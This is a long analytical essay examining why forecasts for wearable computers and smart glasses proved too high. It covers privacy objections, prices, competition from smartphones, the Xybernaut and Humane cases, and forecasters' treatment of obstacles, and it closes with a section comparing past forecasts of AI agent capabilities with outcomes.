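Ambrose, who works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, considers the objections to smart glasses a familiar panic. Critics said similar things about the first cameras and later about camera phones. Police body cameras also met resistance in the 2010s, and the public has since largely accepted them. Ambrose expects people to learn what smart glasses are and what the light means, and thinks existing laws on secret recording can deal with offenders.

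Denning and colleagues accepted that people often change their minds about a technology after repeated exposure, or once they use it themselves. Eight of their participants said one reason bystanders wouldn't expect to be recorded was that the glasses were rare, and one expected people to realize they might be recorded if the glasses became popular.

The public reaction to Meta's glasses has been far milder per pair than the reaction to Google Glass. EssilorLuxottica sold at least 70 times as many pairs of Meta's glasses in 2025 alone as Google ever sold of Glass. The main wave of bans on Meta's glasses came nearly five years after the first Ray-Ban model, whereas a Seattle bar banned Glass before anyone could buy it.

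But the delay has two possible explanations. People may have minded the cameras less, or they may not have noticed them, and the design of Ray-Ban frames makes the second quite likely. If familiarity were the main reason, objections should have faded as the glasses spread, but they multiplied in 2026. That isn't conclusive, since more glasses mean more incidents even if each bystander minds less than before. Repeating interviews like the Seattle ones in the same way every few years would distinguish the two explanations much better than counting bans.

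The phone comparison also supports Ambrose's case less well than it first appears to. Someone filming with a phone usually has to hold it up, which warns other people in a way that glasses don't. People also got used to camera phones partly because institutions restricted them. New York's courts, Ambrose's own example, forbid filming with phones too. Some of this year's bans may therefore be how smart glasses become acceptable elsewhere, much as a rule against phones in changing rooms makes phones easier to accept in the street.

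Bruna's interviews suggest a less comfortable kind of adjustment. Some people film to have evidence if something goes wrong, and among those without glasses there is both resistance and regret at not having had a pair when it would have helped. Bruna finds that the roles of watcher and watched increasingly overlap. Some people may stop objecting to other people's camera glasses because they now wear their own. Others may give up objecting, like the participants in Seattle in 2013 who disliked the thought of cameras everywhere but didn't think one more pair of glasses would make a difference.

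## Did high prices and smartphones matter more than the technology?

Google sold Glass for $1,500, which gave many people a good reason not to buy one even if they had no other objection. Most of them also owned a smartphone that already did much of what Glass did. Either the price or smartphones could have kept sales low even if engineers had fixed the batteries and optics.

### What the devices have cost

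The table gives launch prices in 2026 dollars, rounded and assuming that American consumer prices have risen about 88% since 2001 and 43% since 2013.

| Device | Year | Price at the time | In 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xybernaut Mobile Assistant (belt-worn PC) | 2001 | $3,995 | $7,500 |
| Xybernaut Poma (smaller belt-worn computer) | 2002 | $1,500 | $2,800 |
| Google Glass | 2013 | $1,500 | $2,100 |
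| Microsoft HoloLens | 2016 | $3,000 | $4,200 |
| Magic Leap One | 2018 | $2,295 | $3,000 |
| Meta Quest 2 | 2020 | $299 | $380 |
| Ray-Ban Stories (display-less) | 2021 | $299 | $370 |
| Meta Quest 3 | 2023 | $499 | $550 |
| Apple Vision Pro | 2024 | $3,499 | $3,700 |
| Display-less glasses, average | 2026 | $376 | $376 |

Glasses without a display cost about a twentieth of what a belt-worn PC cost in 2001. But the most ambitious devices have hardly become cheaper since Glass. The Vision Pro cost more in real terms than Glass or the Magic Leap One, and Snap's new Specs, at $2,200, cost about the same as Glass.

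The cheap devices cost less partly because they leave out the hardest component, the see-through display. Some also sell for less than they cost to develop and make. IDC notes that Meta's advertising business pays for large hardware subsidies. Ball cites an estimate that Meta had spent $50 billion on virtual and augmented reality by early 2023, against $6 billion in revenue. That spending comes to about $2,500 for each of the roughly 20 million Quest headsets Meta had sold, although much of the money went to research for future products.

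Price and technology are hard to separate as explanations. A very sharp headset with eye tracking cost $3,500 in 2024 because it was difficult to make.

### Would a lower price have been enough?

Business Insider's research arm assumed a price of about $500 when it forecast sales of 21 million Glass units a year. IDC's current outlook allows a rough test of that reasoning. IDC expects the average price of display-less glasses to fall from $376 in 2026 to $229 in 2030, while shipments rise from 13.6 million to 27.3 million.

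If the lower price caused all of that growth, each 1% price cut raised sales by about 1.4%, since ln(27.3/13.6) ÷ ln(376/229) ≈ 1.4. At that rate, cutting the price of Glass to a third would have multiplied its sales by 3^1.4, or about 4.7. Google sold fewer than 100,000 units, so the total would still have been under half a million. To reach 21 million through price alone, each 1% cut would have had to raise sales by nearly 5%. Demand may respond more strongly when prices are high, but it would have had to respond more than three times as strongly.

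Cheap devices have also failed to keep their users. Gizmodo, citing Meta documents obtained by the Wall Street Journal, reports that Meta had sold 300,000 pairs of Ray-Ban Stories by February 2023 but had only about 27,000 monthly users. About 13% of buyers had returned theirs. Later that year Meta launched a second version with a better camera and sound, and added an AI assistant. The new version also cost $299, so a price cut can't explain why it started the boom in display-less glasses.

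The Quest headsets kept a larger share of their users but still lost most of them. According to The Media Leader's *Meta's Horizon Worlds experience 'underperforming'*, Meta's documents showed in 2022 that more than half of the headsets were out of use six months after purchase. UploadVR (2024) reports nearly 20 million headsets sold by March 2023 and 6.37 million monthly users in October 2022, about a third of the number sold. Ball compared the Quest 2 with the PlayStation 5, which had sold about as well. The average PlayStation 5 owner played for 50 hours a month, and Ball found little evidence of comparable use among Quest owners.

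Retention has improved with better hardware. UploadVR reports that Quest 3 owners return to their apps at a higher rate than owners of earlier models, even though the Quest 3 cost $200 more than the Quest 2 had at launch. Meta's *The State of VR at GDC 2026* (2026) reports that Quest had more users in 2025 than ever before, with teenagers the most active group. The post gives no figure, but the number of users could have grown even as Quest shipments fell steeply that year, because people can keep using headsets they bought earlier.

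The phone-powered viewers of 2016 are an even stronger case, since few people wanted one once phone makers stopped giving them away.

### Xybernaut

The belt-worn PCs in the table came from Xybernaut, a company in Fairfax, Virginia, that went public in 1996. CBS News' *Computer Couture* reports that Xybernaut's president, Edward Newman, called wearables a trillion-dollar market in a speech at a 2001 wearable computing conference and expected them to quickly replace the Palm Pilot and other handheld organisers. "We believe the wearable PC is ready now," Newman said. Xybernaut's sales had risen from $7 million in 1999 to almost $10 million in 2000.

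Newman was more careful about timing than the slogan suggests. He compared the device to a welding mask, which people wear for work but not to a cocktail party. He admitted that ordinary consumers would not be eager to buy it soon, but expected that to change within a few years.

The sales figures also made demand look stronger than it was. Xybernaut had sold only about 1,800 of its Mobile Assistant computers. Its *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2003) gives later totals of about 5,000 units and $22 million, an average of $4,400 each. At that price, 1,800 computers would have brought in about $8 million, less than half of the two years' sales. Most of the rest probably came from consulting and other services.

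British Airways had just tried the computers in a small trial at check-in. The airline's project manager, Karl Brooks, told the Associated Press that staff had nothing against the concept but found the headgear too bulky and the processor too hot. Passengers had mixed opinions, and one called the computers "beastly" because they hid the agent's face. The same problems with weight, heat and bystanders' reactions troubled Glass and the Army's headset more than a decade later.

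Another airline reported better results. In InternetNews' *Wearable, Wireless Chic*, an engineer at American Trans Air says mechanics collected maintenance data faster with Xybernaut devices than by hand. The article announces a Xybernaut partnership, so the example is probably a favourable one, but it is plausible because a mechanic inside an aircraft has no desk, whereas a check-in agent already has a computer on the counter.

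Xybernaut then tried a lower price. It launched the Poma in 2002 at $1,500 and, according to a company filing, sold it below cost to attract "price-sensitive" buyers close to the consumer market. Before the end of the year, Xybernaut had paid the manufacturer $80,000 under an agreement that also released it from buying any more.

Xybernaut had also committed to buying 24,000 computing units from IBM for its next model, nearly five times as many computers as it had sold since 1995. The commitment was part of an order worth more than $40 million, and it was a forecast backed by the company's own money. In March 2003 IBM agreed to cut the order to $4.9 million. Xybernaut expected to sell even those computers at a loss.

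The American Prospect reports that Xybernaut sold 10,000 computers in total between 1990 and 2005 and lost $162 million, or about $16,000 per computer. Xybernaut survived that long by issuing some 200 million shares. In April 2005 its audit committee reported that Newman and his brother Steven, the chief operating officer, had improperly spent company money on personal expenses. Steven Newman predicted that he would be vindicated. The company filed for bankruptcy protection that July. The scandal probably hastened the end, but weak demand came first, since Xybernaut had already lost $136 million by March 2003.

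### What phones took over

Apple launched the iPhone two years after Xybernaut's bankruptcy, so smartphones can't explain why belt-worn PCs failed. Smartphones had a much larger effect on the devices that followed.

The Poma came with a web browser, email, a word processor and a media player. Hitachi, which made the Poma's processor, expected people to use the device for work, browsing and games away from home, according to TechRadar's *The 5 rubbish wearables that actually make Google Glass look cool*. Starner had wanted wearables for taking notes and looking things up in conversation, and Rhodes's Jimminy used the wearer's location. By about 2010 a smartphone could do nearly all of this and also show maps. Newman was right that the Palm Pilot would disappear, but the phone replaced it.

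This left head-worn displays with much less to offer. In 1995, someone who wanted to read an email in the street could wear a computer or wait until they got back to a desk, so a wearable might save them hours. Now they can take out a phone. If that takes five seconds longer than glancing at a display, and they do it 80 times a day, glasses would save them less than seven minutes a day, and they would have to charge and wear another device.

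Ball makes a related argument about headsets. For most people in the world, a smartphone was their first and only computer, or at least their only portable one. A headset is typically the buyer's fourth or fifth, after a PC, phone, tablet and console. Ball concludes that people are unlikely to buy headsets in very large numbers unless a headset can replace one of those devices, even if they enjoy using one occasionally.

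This condition seems too strict. Makers were shipping about 50 million smartwatches a year by 2018, although a smartwatch is often its owner's third or fourth computer and replaces none of the others. Ball also accepts that a new device can succeed as an addition, citing a surgeon who compared operating with a headset to driving with satellite navigation. A weaker condition, that a new device must do something useful that the phone does badly, fits the record better. Wristbands measure a pulse, which a phone in a pocket can't do. Display-less glasses film while the wearer's hands are busy, and warehouse scanners let workers keep both hands on the parcel. Most head-worn displays have instead shown messages and directions that people could already get on their phones.

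Forecasters from 2013 to 2022 knew about smartphones, unlike those in 1999, and many used them to predict how fast headsets would spread, as Zuckerberg did in 2015. That comparison left out the phone's biggest advantage, which was that most buyers had no portable computer to judge it against.

### Assistants meant to replace the phone

In 2024 several companies tried to bypass the phone with devices built for AI. The best known was the Humane AI Pin, a $699 badge that clipped to clothing, answered spoken questions and projected text onto the wearer's palm. It had its own mobile connection, which cost $24 a month, so the first year cost $987 in total. The reviews were dreadful, and The Star's *‘This is going to be painful’* (2024) reports that the founders had warned employees days earlier to expect bad ones.

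Humane had hoped to ship 100,000 pins that year. It had about 10,000 orders by early April, according to Engadget's *Humane is said to be seeking a $1 billion buyout*, and Quartz reported about the same number of shipments four months later. From May to August, customers returned more pins than they bought, leaving about 7,000 in customers' hands. Humane's target was therefore about 10 times the number of pins it shipped and 14 times the number customers kept.

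Humane cut the pin's price to $499 in October, without some of the original accessories (Fortune, 2025). In February 2025 HP agreed to buy parts of the company for $116 million, and Humane retired the pin (Fortune, *HP is acquiring parts of AI Pin startup Humane for $116 million*, 2025). Humane's own first-year forecast had missed by as much as many of the analysts' five-year forecasts for headsets.

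The Rabbit R1, another AI assistant launched that year, cost $199 with no subscription. It was handheld rather than wearable, but it shows how a lower price can affect sales. Rabbit announced more than 100,000 sales in its *quarterly update* (2024), ten times Humane's. A few months later its founder, Jesse Lyu, said that only about 5,000 buyers, at most 5%, were using it daily, according to 9to5Google. The low price persuaded many more people to try an assistant, but most soon went back to their phones.

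Newer devices cost less and mostly don't try to replace the phone. *The hottest AI wearables and gadgets you should know about* (Forristal, 2026) lists pendants and clips that listen to conversations and summarise them, including Bee at $49.99, Omi at $89 and Limitless at $99. Bee works with a phone app. Friend, a pendant sold as a companion, connects to the wearer's phone by Bluetooth.

*Friend's AI pendant returns with a speaker, at double the price* (Popa, 2026) reports that a version of the pendant that can talk went on sale in July for $249, up from $129, and that after 30 days it forgets what it has learned unless the owner pays $9.99 a month. Larger companies are also making AI devices. *Ready or not, here come the AI gadgets* (CBS News, 2026) reports that in September Meta announced a handheld device for Muse, its personal AI agent. These devices will have better assistants than the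 AI Pin had in 2024, but phones now have better assistants too.

### Did phones help wearables more than they hurt them?

Phones also made wearables cheaper and better. Phone makers bought parts by the hundred million, which drove down the price of small screens, cameras, motion sensors and low-power chips. The original Quest ran on a processor that Qualcomm had designed for phones. Adjusted for inflation, Xybernaut charged $7,500 in 2001 for a belt-worn PC with a 500-megahertz processor, while a Quest 2, with far more computing power and a much better display, cost about $380. Subsidies explain some of that difference, but mass production of phones probably explains more.

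Many wearables also rely on a phone for computing and an internet connection. IDC notes that Meta's Ray-Ban glasses need a phone for full functionality and that the glasses from Google and Samsung will depend heavily on one.

In 2003 the watchmaker Fossil began selling a $250 watch that ran the Palm Pilot's software. It had good early reviews, but Fossil removed the first version from its website a year later, and all versions were off the market by 2005. TechRadar blames its bulk and its small, dim screen. Apple's first watch cost slightly more after inflation, at $349 in 2015 (about $490 today, compared with about $450 for Fossil's), but it sold in the millions. Apple had better screens and chips, many of them developed for phones, and its watch could show messages arriving on the wearer's phone.

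For wearables as a whole, phones probably helped more than they hurt, since most of the popular wristbands and watches worked with a phone. Head-worn displays also benefited from cheap phone parts, but phones took over most of the tasks their designers had in mind. Price mattered too, especially for the belt-worn PCs and Glass. But lower prices mainly led more people to try a device, and how many kept using it depended on what it did better than a phone.

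Most of the best-selling display glasses today act as a larger private screen for a phone or another device, at an average price of $516 to $547. IDC expects shipments of display glasses to grow from 3 million in 2026 to 12.2 million in 2030, but its record of forecasting headset shipments is a reason to doubt forecasts that far ahead.

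## Which obstacles did forecasters miss, and which did they name but not count?

Most forecasters who overestimated head-worn computers knew about at least some of the obstacles. They described dim displays, weak batteries or worried bystanders, but still published numbers that were far too high. A forecaster names an obstacle by mentioning it, but counts it only if the forecast number would have been different without it.

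### What the forecasters wrote

In his 1995 interview, Starner put unobtrusive displays first among the things wearables needed, and also named tiny low-power computers, better connectors and shared standards. He still predicted a wearable for almost every college student. Thomas recorded Starner's complaint that the pager, phone, notebook and organiser duplicated each other's hardware. Starner wanted them to share one display and one radio through a network on the body. The duplication ended only because the phone absorbed the other devices.

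At a 1997 workshop, 37 people from 21 organisations discussed wearables. *Issues in Wearable Computing* (Bass, Mann and colleagues, 1997) lists the obstacles the group saw: awkward interfaces, weight, short battery life, surveillance of the wearer, a lack of suitable applications and, for consumers, social acceptability. The group made no sales forecast, and its list leaves out price, the phone and surveillance of bystanders.

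VDC forecast a $563 million market for 2006. Its lead analyst said its survey pointed to possible near-term adoption if products met users' needs for comfort, hands-free use and particular applications, according to LinuxDevices' *Wearable computer market to grow 500% by ’06* (2003). The article adds that almost every current or potential user was "very concerned" about privacy and security.

Deloitte's *Technology, Media & Telecommunications Predictions 2014* (2014) has the widest gap between the obstacles it names and the number it forecasts. Deloitte wrote that smart glasses might never work well in direct sunlight, that their contrast was too low for long videos, and that their arms had very little room for a battery. It expected some schools and courtrooms to ban them, and noted that driving while wearing such a display was already illegal in some places. It doubted that anyone would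 soon, if ever, fit full-screen augmented reality into ordinary $500 sunglasses with a mobile connection. It still forecast demand of over 100 million by 2020, because it saw smart glasses as the next step in the spread of screens.

Price was the only obstacle that clearly affected Deloitte's forecast. Its analysts reasoned that tens of millions of people would consider paying $500 in 2014 and that millions would buy, including early adopters, some of the world's roughly 12 million millionaires, and professionals who test new tools for a living. They forecast sales of four million pairs of smart glasses. IDC counted about 100,000 AR headsets two years later, so the forecast was probably at least 40 times too high.

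In a press release reprinted in PhoneArena's *9 million Google Glass-like devices could ship by 2016*, IHS's Ahadome called the hardware "much less relevant" to the growth of Glass than to that of any other recent personal communications device. IHS's high and low cases differed only in how good they assumed the apps would be.

BI Intelligence factored price and apps into its forecast. According to Business Insider, it also named privacy, safety and the look of the device as obstacles, but expected Google to sort these out gradually. Juniper Research forecast that smart glasses shipments would reach 10 million a year by 2018, mostly to consumers, as prices fell. BGR's *Smart glasses shipments seen hitting 10 million by 2018* (2013) reprints Juniper's warnings that privacy was a hurdle and that glasses had to be much more than second screens. In 2018, IDC expected makers to ship only 4.2 million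 headsets of all kinds that year.

ABI Research counted the obstacles, at least for the year ahead. Its *Smart Glasses Set for Significant Enterprise, Not Consumer, Adoption in 2015* forecast that businesses and public bodies would buy over 90% of that year's smart glasses. ABI analyst Nick Spencer blamed low consumer adoption on poor projectors, short battery life and the device's obtrusiveness. Spencer added that most people either don't need glasses or need prescription lenses, and thought watches and wireless ear buds would suit consumers better.

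Digi-Capital, which advises technology companies, named nearly every obstacle. GamesBeat's *7 factors that will make virtual reality and augmented reality worth $150B* lists what the firm thought the devices had to get right: mobility, vision, immersion, usability, flexibility, wearability and affordability. AR glasses would have to run all day, look as good as the displays in the *Iron Man* films, and replace the smartphone completely. Gaudiosi (2015), in *How augmented reality and virtual reality will generate $150 billion in revenue*, reports that Digi-Capital expected AR to bring in $120 billion of the $150 billion forecast for 2020, despite the failure of Google Glass. Makers shipped about 5.8 million headsets that year, so reaching $150 billion would have required about $26,000 in revenue per headset.

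The table sorts these forecasts. A dash means that the forecaster didn't mention the obstacle.

| Forecast | Optics | Battery | Looks or privacy | Price | Apps and uses | Phone as a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starner, 1995: almost every college student | Named | Named | Named | – | Named | – |
| VDC, 2002–03: $563 million in 2006 | Named | – | Named | Named | Named | – |
| IHS, 2013: up to 6.6 million in 2016 | – | – | – | – | Counted | – |
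| BI Intelligence, 2013: 21 million a year by 2018 | – | – | Named | Counted | Counted | – |
| Juniper, 2013: 10 million in 2018 | – | – | Named | Counted | Named | Named |
| Deloitte, 2014: over 100 million by 2020 | Named | Named | Named | Counted | Named | Only for watches and bands |
| ABI, January 2015: over 90% of sales to organisations | Counted | Counted | Counted | – | Counted | Named |
| Digi-Capital, 2015: $150 billion by 2020 | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named |

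Seven of the eight forecasters mentioned looks or privacy, five mentioned optics and four mentioned the battery, but only ABI counted any of these in its forecast. Press releases leave out most of an analyst's model, so some of the obstacles marked "named" may have affected the forecasts.

Five of the eight forecasters never treated the phone as a rival to head-worn displays. Deloitte was one of them, although its analysts argued that a smart watch would add little for people who look at a phone 120 times a day and already know the time. They didn't extend this reasoning to messages and directions on smart glasses, where it also holds, and predicted that glasses would outsell watches in the long run. Ahadome came closer, noting that Google already supplied much of the same information in other ways, but he took this as a reason to believe the optimistic case.

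### When the text changed and the number didn't

Juniper was gloomier about smart glasses in 2014. The AREA's *Smart Glasses a Niche Product* reports that Juniper now stressed slow social acceptance and the lack of a key use for consumers. Juniper still concluded that shipments wouldn't reach 10 million a year until 2018, the same forecast it had made before.

ABI Research (2015) also dropped its earlier caution, forecasting 21 million AR glasses for 2020 ten months after it called the consumer case weak. Even if ABI expected organisations to buy most of them, the forecast was at least 36 times too high, using a generous estimate of AR's share of the headsets IDC counted.

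Advanced Television's *VR revenue could be $120bn by 2020* (2016) reports that Digi-Capital cut its 2020 figure from $120 billion to $90 billion by moving its AR revenue curve back 12 months, because consumer AR devices looked likely to arrive a year late. This treats the obstacle only as a delay, but if buyers don't want the product, the curve also needs to be lower.

Some analysts were outright sceptics. In Information Age's *You are what you wear*, IDC's Christine Arrington expected fear of the "geek" factor to be a huge obstacle for some time, with consumer applications several years away. Mangalindan (2014), in *Is wearable technology just for geeks?*, quotes the Forrester analyst JP Gownder, who called wearables a "hype bubble" and said most consumers didn't know why they would buy one. Gownder was right about glasses, but he also thought the consumer market for fitness bands was small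 and limited. By 2018, makers were shipping about 95 million wristbands and smartwatches a year.

### The chance that everything is ready at once

Digi-Capital was the only one of the eight to list conditions that devices had to meet together, but it did not estimate the probability that they would. If five conditions are independent and each has an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five is about a third. At 50% each, it is about 3%. With seven conditions at 80% each, it is 21%. To be 80% sure of all seven, a forecaster would have to be about 97% sure of each.

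People tend to overestimate such joint chances. In one experiment, participants could bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting each marble back, or on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. Most chose the seven draws, although their chance of success was 48%, against 50% for the single draw. Tuck School of Business' *The Hidden Danger of Collaboration* describes a similar effect in business, which its researchers call an "intuitive confidence spillover". As one remedy, they suggest hiding the separate probabilities from the person who judges the whole project.

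Multiplying the chances assumes that the conditions are independent. Conditions that share a cause tend to succeed or fail together, which raises the joint chance. Suppose there is a 50% chance that phone makers drive down the cost of the parts that glasses need. If they do, each of the five conditions has a 95% chance of being met, and if they don't, each has a 65% chance. Each condition still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of meeting all five is now 0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.65⁵, or 44%. If the five always succeeded or failed together, it would be 80%. Trade-offs lower the joint chance, as when a brighter display drains the battery sooner. In the worst case the five failures never overlap, so one condition always fails and the joint chance is zero.

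The product also has to wait for the slowest condition. Suppose each of the five conditions independently has a 50% chance of being met by 2020, and the uncertainty in each date follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years. The chance that all five have been met reaches 50% only when each has an 87% chance, since 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5. That happens in the second half of 2025, more than five years later. A forecaster who gives the typical date for one condition as the date for the product will therefore usually be too early.

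Michelin had this problem with a tyre that keeps working after a puncture. CBS News' *Match Your Innovation Strategy to Your Innovation Ecosystem* explains that the tyre, introduced in 1997, needed a warning light on the dashboard, so it only worked in cars designed for it. Carmakers often settled their designs three to four years before volume production, and garages had to buy new equipment. Nine years after its launch, the tyre was standard on only a handful of models.

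### Small bases, paying customers and high cases

Forecasters also extrapolated from very small markets. IHS's optimistic case required growth of about 240% a year from a base of 50,000 smart glasses. Juniper's forecast of 10 million in 2018 required about 158% a year from 87,000 in 2013. At half that rate, makers would have shipped 1.6 million in 2018, less than a sixth of the forecast. The early growth was also weak evidence of consumer demand because, by IHS's own account, most buyers in 2013 were developers.

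Luu, a programmer who graded the predictions of well-known futurists, found the same habit in Kurzweil. By Luu's count, only 7% of one published list of Kurzweil's predictions came true, which Luu blames on a belief that exponential growth would continue almost everywhere. Luu also found that poor predictors rarely examined their errors seriously, while relatively accurate ones knew their subject deeply and tended to learn from mistakes. The evidence on the accurate predictors is weaker, because Luu picked them from memory. But IDC's headset forecasts fit the pattern, since their error per year hardly changed from 2017 on.

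Many forecasters sold their work to people who hoped the market would be large. VDC charged $5,950 for its report, and Digi-Capital's clients included companies building the hardware and software. This can inflate forecasts without any dishonesty, because few companies would pay for a long report on a market that will stay tiny. VDC's survey respondents weren't typical either, since nearly 60% of them had a firm understanding of wearable computing in 2003, including its largest suppliers.

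Incentives can't be the whole explanation, though. IDC sold forecasts for wristbands to the same industry and got them nearly right, and Omdia's 2025 forecast for AI glasses was too low.

High cases also became the headline. In January 2016 the investment bank Goldman Sachs published three scenarios for VR and AR in 2025, including hardware and software:

| Scenario | Hardware | Software | Total |
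|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated uptake | $110 billion | $72 billion | $182 billion |
| Base case | $45 billion | $35 billion | $80 billion |
| Delayed uptake | $15 billion | $8 billion | $23 billion |

Next TV's *Virtual Reality's $182 Billion Future* put the largest number in its title, presented $80 billion as the slower pace and left out the third scenario. Some of this kind of selection came from the forecasters themselves. IHS's press release opened with its upside case of "almost 10 million" smart glasses.

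Quoting the middle or low case would have reduced the error but not removed it. Goldman Sachs's base case assumed sales of 125 million headsets a year by 2025, about eight times the 14.8 million devices that IDC's figures imply, even though that count includes glasses without displays. At a generous average of $500 each, those devices would have brought in $7.4 billion, about half the hardware revenue in Goldman's most pessimistic scenario.

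### How accurate are technology forecasts in general?

Forecasts for other technologies have also done poorly. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, of the Hudson Institute think tank, listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright had a panel grade the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) and found that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time.

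Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, estimates that about 45% of Kahn and Wiener's 100 main forecasts came true. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations as even bets, "give or take a factor of five", which means chances of roughly 17% to 83%. The main 100 should therefore have had chances above 83%, nearly twice the actual success rate. Muehlhauser warns that many of the predictions were vague, and that nobody asked other experts to judge the same list at the time.

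The panel judged about 80% of the predictions about computers and communication correct, compared with about half or less in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to trends that forecasters could extend, since computing and communication were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967. Forecasts about wearable computers may be less accurate because wearables depend only partly on such trends. Processors and memory follow them, but batteries improve slowly, and forecasters can't use cost trends to predict whether strangers will accept a camera.

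Kahn and Wiener's 100 predictions were also mostly capability forecasts, which don't depend on whether people want the result. *The future is not what it used to be*, by the economist Kay (1998), gives automated grocery and department stores as an example of a feasible but unwanted technology. Kay suspects that electronics, the one large field where Kahn and his colleagues underestimated progress, has misled people about how fast everything else changes.

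These results don't justify cutting every forecast by the same factor. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* describes wireless telephony as a technology whose success surprised even some of its promoters. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2007) found that manufacturers adopted the internet much faster in the 1990s than forecasters had expected, while the integration technologies of the 1980s fell short of expectations.

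### Dropping a requirement

Multiplying the chances of meeting each condition can also make a forecaster too pessimistic, because a manufacturer can remove some conditions by making a simpler product.

Meta's display-less glasses need to meet only about three of Digi-Capital's seven conditions: they have to be easy to use, pleasant to wear and affordable. Vision and immersion don't matter without a display. The glasses also rely on the owner's phone and do only a few things, so they don't need to meet the other two conditions. If each condition has an independent 80% chance of being met, needing three instead of seven raises the chance of meeting them all from 21% to 51%. Dropping the display also removed the waveguide, the projector, the need for an image bright enough to see in sunlight and a steady drain on the battery, but it didn't address bystanders' concerns because the glasses still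 have a camera.

In 2013, IHS described something close to this product in its pessimistic scenario, where smart glasses became little more than wearable cameras and competed with GoPro in a market worth just over $200 million a year. Its press release contrasted this with the multibillion-dollar market that smart glasses could reach with wider uses. Meta shipped 7.4 million glasses in 2025, which would have sold for about $2.8 billion at $376 each, IDC's average 2026 price for display-less glasses.

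Ahadome reasonably argued that people value a device less if they use it only occasionally, and few buyers kept using the first Ray-Ban model. The spoken AI assistant in the second version gave the glasses more uses without bringing back the display.

Forecasters could have seen earlier that a wearable computer didn't need a screen, because warehouse workers were already taking spoken instructions from Vocollect's computers in 2000. Of the table's six forecasts that dealt with glasses, only ABI's recommended something similar for consumers, when Spencer suggested ear buds.

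## What has been forecast for AI agents, and what happened?

Forecasts for AI agents are newer than those for glasses. Most date from 2024 or later, and many of their target dates are still ahead. Among those that have come due, forecasts of AI's capabilities were mostly too low or slightly too high. The errors in forecasts of its use varied more. Forecasters underestimated how much customers would pay for AI, but the boldest forecast for the number of agents was probably more than 50 times too high, and several others are too vague to score.

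### The mathematics olympiad

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Among other things, they forecast when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

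A forecast ratio doesn't work for a single event that either happens or doesn't, so the usual measure is the Brier score. This is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and the experts about 0.84, both far worse than a 50% forecast.

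They also underestimated AI on three written tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average across all four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes a 9.7% chance and experts gave them 24.6%.

The tournament's forecasts for climate technology, by contrast, were too high. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median forecasts were 0.32 million tonnes from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts, or 32 and 60 times the actual amount. Forecasters in the same tournament were far too cautious about software, but as wrong about a machine that somebody has to build and pay for as IHS was about smart glasses. Six questions are a small sample, but the pattern fits the wearable record.

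### Time horizons

The tournament's AI questions were about tests, but agents have to carry out long tasks. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), at the nonprofit evaluator METR, proposed measuring the ability to do this with the time horizon. They timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and had AI agents attempt the same tasks. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people, not how long the agent runs.

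METR assumes that an agent's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. In its simplest form the curve is p = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. The agent has a 50% chance of success on a task of length h and, if b is 1, an 80% chance on a task a quarter as long.

In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

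That is much faster than the original trend, in which the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). A forecaster who extended that trend from one hour in March 2025 would have expected 2^(20/7), or about 7 hours, by November 2026, so the ratio of forecast to outcome is about 0.3. That forecast was too low by a factor of 2.2 a year, whereas IDC's headset forecasts were too high by a factor of about 1.5 a year.

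The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

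Equal proportional increases in task length also don't always represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This made some of the early growth easier to achieve, but it can't explain the growth since March 2025, which began above 30 minutes.

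*I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a post by a METR researcher on the blog Planned Obsolescence, shows how hard the trend is to forecast, even for insiders. In mid-January 2026, the researcher's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a range of 15 to 40. Weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, more than double the previous best. The researcher called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

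So far the January forecast looks better. If November's 27 hours grows at METR's rate, it will reach about 35 hours by the end of the year, which is inside the original range and roughly a third of the researcher's revised guess of 100 hours. The comparison isn't quite fair, because METR has since changed its tasks and the revised guess referred to the older kind. But the revision relied heavily on one measurement with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

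### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's software tasks have checkable answers, which makes them easier both to score and to train for. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for correct results, so they need a quick way to identify them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy, and cautioned that it may not extend to other work.

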